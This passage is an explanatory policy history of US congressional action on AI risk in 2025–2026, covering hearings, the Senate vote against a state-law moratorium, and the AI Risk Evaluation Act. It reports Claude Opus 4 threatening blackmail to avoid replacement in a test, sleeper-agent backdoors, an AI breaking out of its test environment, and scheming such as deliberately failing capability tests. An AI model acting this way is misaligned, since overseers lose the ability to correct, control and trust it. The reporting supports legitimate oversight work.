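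On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill, the NDAA. It was one of more than 230 amendments submitted that day, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 text already covered independent contractors.

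Both House sponsors had moved on to broader bills by then. Obernolte was working with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lieu put whistleblower protections into a wide-ranging bill that he called "not designed to be controversial".

Employees of AI laboratories issued new public warnings in 2026, but there is no good evidence that these improved the bill's prospects. In June the proposal took a new route as an amendment to the defense bill, which also moved slowly. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 8 the House sponsor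 was still preparing a new text of the defense bill for introduction, so the amendment's protections were not yet law, whether or not negotiators had accepted it.

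## The House China committee hearing of June 2025

On June 25, 2025, seven weeks after the Senate Commerce hearing, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on AI. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present, eight from each party. Fourteen of them spoke in 100 minutes. The hearing's subtitle was "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and the committee's chair, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened it by describing "a new Cold War" with China. But some members asked directly about loss of control over AI, which no senator had done at the May hearing.

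The choice of witnesses helps explain the difference. All four witnesses at the May hearing were technology executives. Moolenaar's committee heard from only one, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The others were Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, and Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute. Beall and Clark both raised the danger in their opening statements.

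### Beall's two races

Beall argued that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial, military and political advantage, which he called "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The second was toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability in most domains. He compared the gap between such a system and people to the gap between people and snails. He described the second race as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of very advanced systems.

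The winner of the first race gains markets and weapons, but the winner of the second, the race to superintelligence, may gain nothing if it cannot control what it has built. Beall (2025) wrote in his testimony that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States and China might need a treaty. He was less blunt at the hearing, where he said the United States should consider a "narrow dialogue" with China if powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Any understanding would depend on ways to verify it, and the two countries would keep competing in everything else.

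Beall summed up his advice as "protect, promote, and prepare":

- **Protect.** The government should keep American technology from the Chinese military. He cited an estimate by two think tanks that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024.
- **Promote.** The country should deregulate, build faster and get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers sooner.
- **Prepare.** Congress should set up a classified testing program to measure the risk of loss of control and the risk that people would turn AI systems into weapons. Members needed the data, he said, to make informed choices.

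Three months later, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing program at the Energy Department.

Speeding up the first race also brings the second closer, because the same companies, chips and models are in both. Beall addressed this tension by arguing that relative speed matters more than absolute speed. If the United States slowed China down, mainly by controlling chips, it could keep its lead and still move forward with care. That would work only if American companies used the lead to be careful. But they also compete with one another, and nothing in the "promote" part of his plan would stop them from using the extra time to build faster.

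### Clark's testimony and the blackmail test

In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) said that winning the AI race was "necessary but not sufficient" because the United States also had to get safety right. He thought "powerful AI", which he likened to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. He warned that people could misuse such systems and that the systems could do things their creators did not intend.

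Clark's evidence on misuse concerned R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had attracted wide attention that January. Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated R1, which refused to answer four. Two Claude models refused 13 and 12, or about half, which was roughly the rate Anthropic expected. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers that September, Clark (2025) also said that the R1 models were not capable enough to create materially new risks to national security.

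His evidence on unintended behavior was a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. It went as follows:

1. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company.
2. They gave it access to emails. These implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair.
3. In some versions of the scenario, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in an attempt to preserve itself.

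Clark said that models from every major AI developer behaved similarly when tested. He also said that this was an "extreme experimental situation" and that Anthropic had not seen such behavior in the real world. He did not say how often the behavior occurred.

The test shows that a model may choose blackmail when testers supply both a motive and a secret. It does not show how a model behaves in ordinary office work, where the two seldom occur together. It also does not support Clark's conclusion that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China", because the model that attempted blackmail was American. Anthropic had found and published the problem, which is useful, but Clark did not tell the committee that the company had fixed it.

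Clark asked for tighter export controls, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies and more money for testing at CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department. He wanted the tests to cover both weapons and behavior like the blackmail, but he did not ask Congress to make testing compulsory. Under Anthropic's agreement with the government, the company decides whether and when to release a model.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether developers of some high-risk applications should have to undergo third-party checks, even if only against their own standards. Clark thought it was too early to require this because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By his own forecast, taking a year would have left Congress about six months to make the tests mandatory before powerful AI arrived. The blogger Zvi argued in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that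 Clark should have said yes, since a government can start moving toward a testing requirement before it has settled every test. Clark's caution is more defensible if a bad test would give false assurance, but he did not make that argument.

### Mahnken's warning against slowing down

*Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (Mahnken, 2025) describes two ways the United States could lose. It could slow down out of fear until China overtook it, or it could carelessly let China take its inventions and data. Mahnken did not oppose all regulation, and told the committee that it would be a mistake "just to let the free market rule" because China takes advantage of open markets.

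Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," Mahnken said. He worried most that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation, though he gave no evidence.

Clark disagreed that safety and speed were in conflict. Airbags and seat belts had made people more willing to buy cars, he said, and reliable AI would sell better too. Zvi thought that was mostly right for the models of 2025 but expected harder trade-offs later. There was one in Clark's own testimony, where he estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check an outside model for a "sleeper agent", a hidden behavior that a trigger word sets off. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't notice a sleeper agent,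 so a company in a close race may not want to wait a month to look for one.

Mahnken also described a catastrophe that would not involve loss of control. Chinese commanders might trust an AI system that claimed to have found the perfect plan, he said, and start a war they could not win.

### How many members raised loss of control

Four of the 14 members who spoke raised loss of control. The members divide roughly as follows:

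- **Loss of control:** Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, and Republicans Neal Dunn of Florida and Nathaniel Moran of Texas.
- **Mostly chips, energy and Chinese AI:** Republicans Moolenaar, Ashley Hinson of Iowa and Zach Nunn of Iowa, and Democrat Ritchie Torres of New York.
- **Other risks, jobs or regulation:** Republicans Johnson and Darin LaHood of Illinois, and Democrats Khanna, Seth Moulton of Massachusetts, André Carson of Indiana and Shontel Brown of Ohio.

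A more generous count might include Khanna and Moulton, though neither mentioned a system escaping its operators' control. Khanna's question about outside checks could apply to loss of control, and Moulton wanted an international agreement on extreme uses of AI.

Tokuda came closest to Beall's position. She asked whether loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had used most of her five minutes on budget cuts and whether AI companies should pay for infrastructure, so she requested written answers. Clark's written answers from September cover only questions from Moulton and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat.

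Dunn asked whether he should worry about the blackmail test. Clark said no, because American companies do such research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months before changing, and Clark explained sleeper agents. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. His doubt was reasonable, because publishing a test result does not remove the danger.

Representative Moran (not the Senator Moran of the 2024 licensing plan) said that American innovators would win if the government got out of their way. He also said that AI systems would soon do their own research and write their own rules, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". He asked Beall for the red line that China must not cross. Beall replied that the danger starts when a system can build its own successors, and that the government needed to be testing by that point. His answer applied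 to American systems as much as Chinese ones. Moran agreed that this was a critical line, then repeated that the country had to win the race. Clark said that nobody would want an AI that occasionally attempts blackmail to design the next one.

Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", though he was talking at least partly about China. He then said that losing the race could cause a global crisis, concluded that "we have got to win", and asked about the location of data centers.

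Torres took nearly the opposite view from Beall. He wanted the United States to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else. This would be true only if that country could control the superintelligence. Torres asked Clark about this, and Clark talked about energy and private companies. Nobody asked Torres or Beall about the conflict between their views.

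Hinson asked Clark how Anthropic handled possible conflicts of interest, given that some of its staff had worked in the Biden administration or at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Clark replied that the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". The exchange suggests that some Republicans could distrust Anthropic for its political connections, even though it was known for its concern about safety.

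LaHood, who also sponsored a bill on protecting AI models from theft, asked whether a patchwork of state laws would hold the country back. Beall and Clark both wanted federal rules, but Clark told Moulton that states should keep the option to act if Congress did not pass any.

### Moulton's proposed convention

Moulton, who had warned about autonomous weapons in a newspaper article two years earlier, argued that domestic rules would not be enough. He called for an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". When he asked Mahnken which rules should be non-negotiable, Mahnken had none to suggest and said that the world was very far from such an agreement.

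Beall suggested three subjects for it: the effect of AI on the military balance between major powers, weapons that can kill without a human decision, and superintelligence. Clark wrote in his answer that people should stay involved in high-risk decisions. To promote such norms, he advised Congress to strengthen export controls, speed up the government's use of AI and establish CAISI permanently in law.

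Moulton's convention would deal mainly with how armies use AI, and he was much less worried about American conduct than about China's. Such rules would be hard to enforce because a country can gain an advantage in war by breaking them. Beall's dialogue on superintelligence might have better prospects in one respect, because neither government would benefit from losing control of its own system. But a government confident of keeping control would still have a reason to cheat, and cheating would be difficult to detect. Mahnken noted that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the technology was well defined and few people had it, but AI is easier to copy.

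### The AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced his own bill in his opening statement. He played a film clip of people fighting what he called a "rogue AI army" and mentioned a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted a bunker before the company released AGI. He said that Congress should want safer AI instead of bunkers, and that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe".

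He said that his AGI Safety Act would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He did not say which agency would judge a system, what test it would use or what penalty a developer would face.

The second requirement is easier to apply. Blackmail is a crime, so a model that did in a real company what Claude did in the test would break the rule, and a court could examine the evidence. The first requirement concerns a model's aims, which may not show in its behavior until something triggers them. Zvi agreed that both were common sense but pointed out that nobody knows how to guarantee either. If the bill had barred release until a developer could prove both, it might have kept AGI off the market indefinitely. Supporters might welcome that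 result, but Cruz would have considered such a rule the "prior approval" that he and Altman had condemned in May.

A rule about release would also not cover internal use. A company could use a model for months, including to design its successor, without releasing it. Moran and Beall discussed this situation later in the hearing.

*You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew readers' attention to the bill and noted that Krishnamoorthi had not yet introduced it. There is no sign that he had done so by December 2026. The announcement is evidence of his concern, but until he introduced the bill, no colleague had to decide whether to cosponsor it.

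### Two bills about China

Members discussed two other bills in more detail. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and require companies to alert the government when they detect that chips have been diverted. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced on the day of the hearing, would ban federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi's main example was DeepSeek, which states in its privacy policy that it stores users' information on servers in China.

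Both bills aim to keep technology or data away from rival governments. Neither would apply if a California company trained a model on legally purchased chips and then lost control of the model. The No Adversarial AI Act could protect an agency from a Chinese model with a sleeper agent, but that would be sabotage by a developer who was still in control of the model.

The Chip Security Act might help indirectly. Slowing Chinese developers could give American companies more time for safety work, and a system for locating chips could help two governments check that neither was secretly training a superintelligence. Moolenaar presented the bill as a measure against smuggling and did not make either argument.

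### Whether the hearing was a turning point

Some commentators were enthusiastic. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an edition of Transformer's weekly newsletter, described a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The forum post *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025) argued that the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians treat as acceptable, was shifting rapidly in Washington.

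At the Senate hearing in May, the nearest any senator came to discussing loss of control was a vague question about "the singularity". In June, House members of both parties cited specific experiments and asked follow-up questions. But the Senate hearing took place before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so senators could not have asked about its blackmail test. Two of the three witnesses in June also wanted to discuss loss of control. We therefore cannot tell how much members' opinions had changed in the seven weeks between the hearings.

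The enthusiasm also depended on which remarks people quoted. Transformer included Johnson's line about urgency but left out what came next, about winning the race. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported a debate about keeping ahead of China and did not mention the blackmail test or Tokuda's question. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, and the Fox version is closer to how members spent most of their time. Zvi, who went through the whole hearing, found that most of the talk assumed beating China was what mattered. He was grateful for the exceptions and called them "a start".

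Transformer acknowledged that its optimism might be "wishful thinking". It pointed to a similar burst of interest in 2023 and noted that Congress seemed about to block state AI laws for ten years.

The committee also had limited power to turn concern into law. As a select committee, it can investigate and hold hearings, but it cannot mark up a bill and send it to the House. Its members have to persuade other committees, where even their proposals on China could stall. Moolenaar later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies certify that American buyers had priority before exporting advanced chips to countries such as China. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill only as introduced.

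In July 2026, Moran followed up by introducing a bill with Ted Lieu that would require shutdown controls for the most powerful AI systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office.

By then, House members who had not been at the hearing were voicing similar fears. At a roundtable in April 2026, where Beall spoke again, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, on Rep. Min's website. Later that year George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed monitoring how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own, which is close to the red line Beall had described to Moran. Whitesides' office announced the bill in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan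 Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which cited as a cause for concern an incident a month earlier, when an AI system broke out of its test environment and into another company's systems.

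## The Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws

On July 1, 2025, six days after the House China committee hearing, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a measure from a budget bill that would have deterred states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Supporters called it a moratorium or a pause. It was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides or bars state law, but it would not have replaced state rules with federal ones.

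### The House text

Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained most of President Trump's tax and spending plans. The House version would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covers software that produces a score or recommendation to guide a human decision, so the ban could have applied to tenant-screening programs as well as frontier models.

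The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the proposal 29–24 on May 14, after rejecting an amendment by Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to remove it from the bill, according to Inside Global Tech. Before the full House voted, Republicans limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported. The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22.

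That result is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, which was a small part of a bill more than 1,000 pages long. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had.

The House text had no exception for laws about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and imposes civil penalties on those that don't. If the House text had become law, California could not have enforced that requirement until 2035.

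### The parliamentarian and the broadband money

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill exempt from the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The Byrd Rule limits such bills to budget matters, and the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether each provision complies.

A ban on enforcing state laws does not obviously affect the federal budget. On June 3, a Democratic senator promised to challenge the ban on that ground, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). The printed text lists Jeff Merkley of Oregon as the speaker, but it was almost certainly Edward Markey, because the senator says he wrote the AI Civil Rights Act, which is Markey's bill.

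Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handled the provision in the Senate, answered the budget objection by making the ban a condition for receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. BEAD is a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service, and the bill would add $500 million to it. Inside Global Tech (2025) explained that tying the ban to federal spending made a favorable ruling more likely. The parliamentarian cleared the provision around June 22.

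Senators then disagreed about how much money a state would lose by enforcing its AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, but Democrats feared it applied to the whole program. The parliamentarian reopened the review and ruled on June 27 that the provision could stay if the condition covered only the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

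Split equally among the 50 states, $500 million would give each state $10 million, while $42.45 billion would give each about $850 million. Transformer expected that California and New York might decide regulating AI was worth the cost if only the smaller sum was at risk. *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, published by Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, described the program as optional.

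Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought the text still put the full $42.45 billion at risk, though they were not certain a court would agree. The wording of the last version supports their concern, because it would have let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause, without limiting this to the new funds. A state could have avoided this risk by refusing the new money, but one that accepted $10 million might have risked losing far more than that.

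### The Republican objectors and the two-day compromise

If all 47 Democrats and independents in the Senate voted to strike the moratorium, they needed only four Republicans to reach 51.

In the last week of June, Republicans including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly asked the majority leader, John Thune, to remove the moratorium. According to Transformer, Rick Scott of Florida, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota had also expressed dissatisfaction. Jim Banks of Indiana and John Curtis of Utah were unsure. Hawley said he would offer an amendment to delete the moratorium, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025). He reportedly planned to offer it with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee.

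On June 29, Cruz tried to win Blackburn over with a compromise amendment. The amendment, which the Congressional Record prints in full, would have shortened the pause to five years and let states keep enforcing certain kinds of law, including laws on child safety online, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

To qualify for these exceptions, a law had to be "generally applicable", meaning that it did not single out AI, and it could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The second condition worried EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, because a law that protects people from an AI product will usually burden that product. For example, Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. A company that generates songs could have argued that getting permission from every singer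 was a disproportionate burden, and Tennessee would have had to defend the law in court.

A state law on catastrophic risk would have fared worse. A law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans would have failed the first condition because it singles out AI. Cruz made concessions to senators worried about children and musicians, but no senator in the negotiation appears to have asked for one on catastrophic risk.

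The compromise satisfied few of the moratorium's critics. Cantwell called it "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reports that about 140 mostly left-leaning groups signed a letter against it, and that Blackburn heard from angry conservatives, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who phoned her about it. According to AP, conservative activist Mike Davis urged Bannon's audience to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies, and texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral.

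On Monday night Blackburn withdrew her support. She said in a statement to MeriTalk that the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the whole section. Inside Privacy also named Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, among the senators behind the amendment.

### The vote

Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday, during an overnight series of votes on amendments, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025). He told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it "would have passed easily". He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, California governor Gavin Newsom and groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI". PBS News pointed out that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium.

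Cruz then withdrew the compromise. Because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", he suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead.

The Senate voted 99–1 to strike the section in roll call vote 363, on amendment 2814. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. Someone with knowledge of the matter told Perrigo and Chow that Tillis's vote may have been a mistake.

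The amendment removed both the $500 million and the condition attached to it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 later that day, the House accepted it on July 3, and Trump signed it on July 4.

### The reasons each side gave

Supporters mostly argued that AI companies needed one set of rules. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, in an AP story carried by MarketBeat. Cruz also argued more broadly for light regulation and cited the race with China. OpenAI and Google had also argued against a patchwork of state laws, and the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed the moratorium.

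The patchwork argument, which Michael Intrator of CoreWeave had also made at the May hearing, is a good reason for a national standard, but the moratorium did not include one. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so opponents had reason to doubt that it would write AI rules during a ten-year pause.

Among the opponents, Blackburn, Cantwell and Markey explained their position most fully. Ranked roughly by how often they gave each reason, their objections were:

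- **Children.** All three raised this. Blackburn told the Senate that the states "are the ones that are protecting children in the virtual space". Markey gave the example of platforms that advertise dangerous weight-loss drugs to teenage girls.
- **Consumer protection.** All three raised this as well. After the vote, Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that states could fight robocalls and deepfakes. Markey also named algorithms that deny medical care to older people or discriminate in hiring.
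- **States' rights.** All three defended the states' power to act. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, argued that states can respond quickly to a new problem and that Congress can later choose the best of their solutions.
- **Artists.** This was mainly Blackburn's concern. Nashville's music industry is in her state, and she named the ELVIS Act in her article.
- **Catastrophic risk.** None of the three gave this as a reason.

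The sample is small, so the order of the first three means little. Other Republicans also defended their states' existing AI laws and worried about losing internet grants, according to Axios (2025). Many of the objections came with hostility to large technology companies. In an AP story carried by MarketBeat, Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, said "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans had made the difference.

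Two members came close to discussing the risks of advanced AI. Markey spoke of AI "in the wrong hands" but did not specify who might misuse it or how. Greene went further, writing that people had "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. Her worry could include loss of control, but she did not mention it, and she called the ban a violation of states' rights.

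The clearest argument about loss of control came from outside Congress, from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety. He told Perrigo and Chow that the heads of AI companies "have admitted they cannot control the very systems they're building".

### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

Tegmark also said that the vote showed "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok". The count is weak evidence for that claim because it includes Cruz and other senators who had supported the moratorium. According to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*, the proposal lost virtually all its support before the vote.

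By then supporters had little reason to keep defending the section. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins could strike it if every Democrat and independent joined them. Any other Republican who voted to keep it would have been on the losing side, and an election opponent could have used the vote in a campaign advertisement about children and technology companies. Republican leaders also wanted to finish the bill by July 4.

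A better estimate of firm opposition is about 54 senators, counting the 47 Democrats and independents and the seven Republicans who had objected in public or backed the amendment. This may be slightly high, because Perrigo and Chow say only that "most" Democrats opposed the moratorium, and because some of the seven Republicans might have accepted a milder version. It may be too low if other Republicans objected privately. If Cruz was right that the compromise would have passed easily, many of the senators who voted to strike the ten-year moratorium would have accepted a five-year one.

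Even 54 votes would be significant, because the Senate divided almost exactly by party on most amendments that night, with counts such as 47–53. On this one, several Republicans opposed a provision that the White House and their own leaders had backed. They were willing to defend state regulation of AI against the technology industry, at least when it protected children or musicians.

The vote does not show how many senators were worried about advanced AI, because a senator could vote to strike the moratorium without knowing about loss of control, and one who feared it could still prefer a single federal law. Opposition to the moratorium and concern about advanced AI overlapped somewhat. Hawley opposed the moratorium and three months later proposed mandatory testing of frontier models with Richard Blumenthal. But Paul and Johnson, who also objected to the moratorium, were not original sponsors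 of that bill.

The vote mattered more for its effect on catastrophic risk than as evidence of what senators thought about it. It left states free to regulate frontier developers without losing federal money, and California and New York both enacted laws regulating them before the end of the year.

### The defense bill and the executive order

The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* reported that supporters were soon planning another attempt in Congress. In September, Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) in the House. It would combine a temporary moratorium with a national plan for American leadership in AI.

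In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the defense authorization bill (NDAA). On November 18, Trump publicly urged Congress to adopt one federal standard, either in that bill or separately. Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and in July supporters had been unable to hold even a simple majority.

Many of the same people objected again, including Hawley, Democrats in both chambers and Republican state officials. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would look for another place for the measure. The defense bill that Congress passed that month did not include it.

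Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order relied on federal agencies to put pressure on states:

1. **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce.
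2. **A list of state laws.** The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
3. **Money.** States with such laws could lose access to some remaining BEAD funds. This revived the financial pressure that the Senate had voted to remove in July.
4. **Legislation.** Sacks and Kratsios would draft a bill for Congress to override state laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

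The order was weaker than the House moratorium because states could keep enforcing their laws unless a court stopped them. A state willing to give up the money and defend itself in court did not have to change anything.

The White House took some objections to preemption seriously, and its order said the draft bill should not override state laws on child safety, data centers or the government's own use of AI. The order did not list catastrophic risk among these exceptions. In 2026 members of Congress wrote bills that would both preempt state laws and impose federal safety duties on frontier developers.

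## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: what it would require

On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department and forbid them to release a model if they refused. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign of continuing "bipartisan appetite" for dealing with the biggest risks of AI, while the White House was warning that regulation could hold the country back.

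The two senators proposed a license for advanced models in 2023, but their 2025 bill would postpone that decision. Its stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later rules, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As of June 2026, the bill had seen no action since its referral to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The text published by the U.S. Senate is only a few pages long and does not define some of its most important terms.

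### Which models and developers it covers

The bill applies to any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train, regardless of its purpose or abilities. The Romney bill of 2024 had the same threshold.

The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition by rule, for example one based on a model's capabilities, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Changing the threshold would therefore be almost as hard as passing a new bill. European Union officials have more freedom because they can adjust the EU's threshold and can also single out a model below it for its capabilities (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). Hawley and Blumenthal's approach leaves the decision to elected members, but Congress might not update the definition as the technology changes.

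A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Anyone who takes steps to start a training run also counts as a developer. The bill has no exemption for small companies, universities or nonprofits. By comparison, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have exempted developers that spent less than $100 million on computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

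To "deploy" a system means to release it, sell it or otherwise give access to it outside the developer's custody. This includes publishing the weights for anyone to download. It also includes selling access over the internet while keeping the weights on the company's own servers, which is how most leading American models reach users.

### What the government would test for

The Energy Department would collect data on how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists six kinds:

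- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government will turn the system into a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming
- an attempt at any of the above

The Romney bill would have tested only for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act lists loss of control and scheming as separate items, so a model could cause an incident even if no user meant harm. But its weapons item is oddly narrow. An American acting alone who used a model to make a pathogen would not belong to a foreign group, so the department would have to decide whether that person was an "adversary of the United States Government".

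The fourth item reflects Hawley's interest in jobs as well as catastrophe. Because it uses "and", it literally covers only a model that damages civil liberties, competition and labor markets together. The senators probably meant that damage to any one of them would be enough.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
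2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
3. changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
4. operates beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended
5. pursues goals different from those they intended
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
7. otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

Loss of control ordinarily also means that the operators cannot reliably correct or stop the system. The bill's definition leaves this out, and only its seventh clause mentions harm. Some of the clauses would cover everyday malfunctions. A chatbot that answers in English after its developer instructs it to answer in French has behaved contrary to its instructions, and a customer service assistant that starts giving tax advice has gone beyond its intended scope.

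Developers would not pay fines for incidents, but the wide definition could make the data less useful. If a model disobeys its developer's instructions in one conversation out of 1,000, for example, the chance that it will do so at least once in 10,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 percent. Nearly every model would be almost certain to have an "incident", so a single figure for that likelihood would not help Congress tell a dangerous model from one that is merely error-prone. The department could avoid this problem by reporting on each clause separately, which the bill allows. One advantage of the wide definition is that a developer could not dismiss a worrying result on the ground that its staff had stopped the model in time.

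The bill defines scheming as behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Claude Opus 4's threat in the blackmail test that Jack Clark described to the House China committee in June probably fits the sixth clause on loss of control. It is less clearly scheming, because a blackmailer makes the threat openly. A model that deliberately failed a test of its hacking skills would be a better example of scheming.

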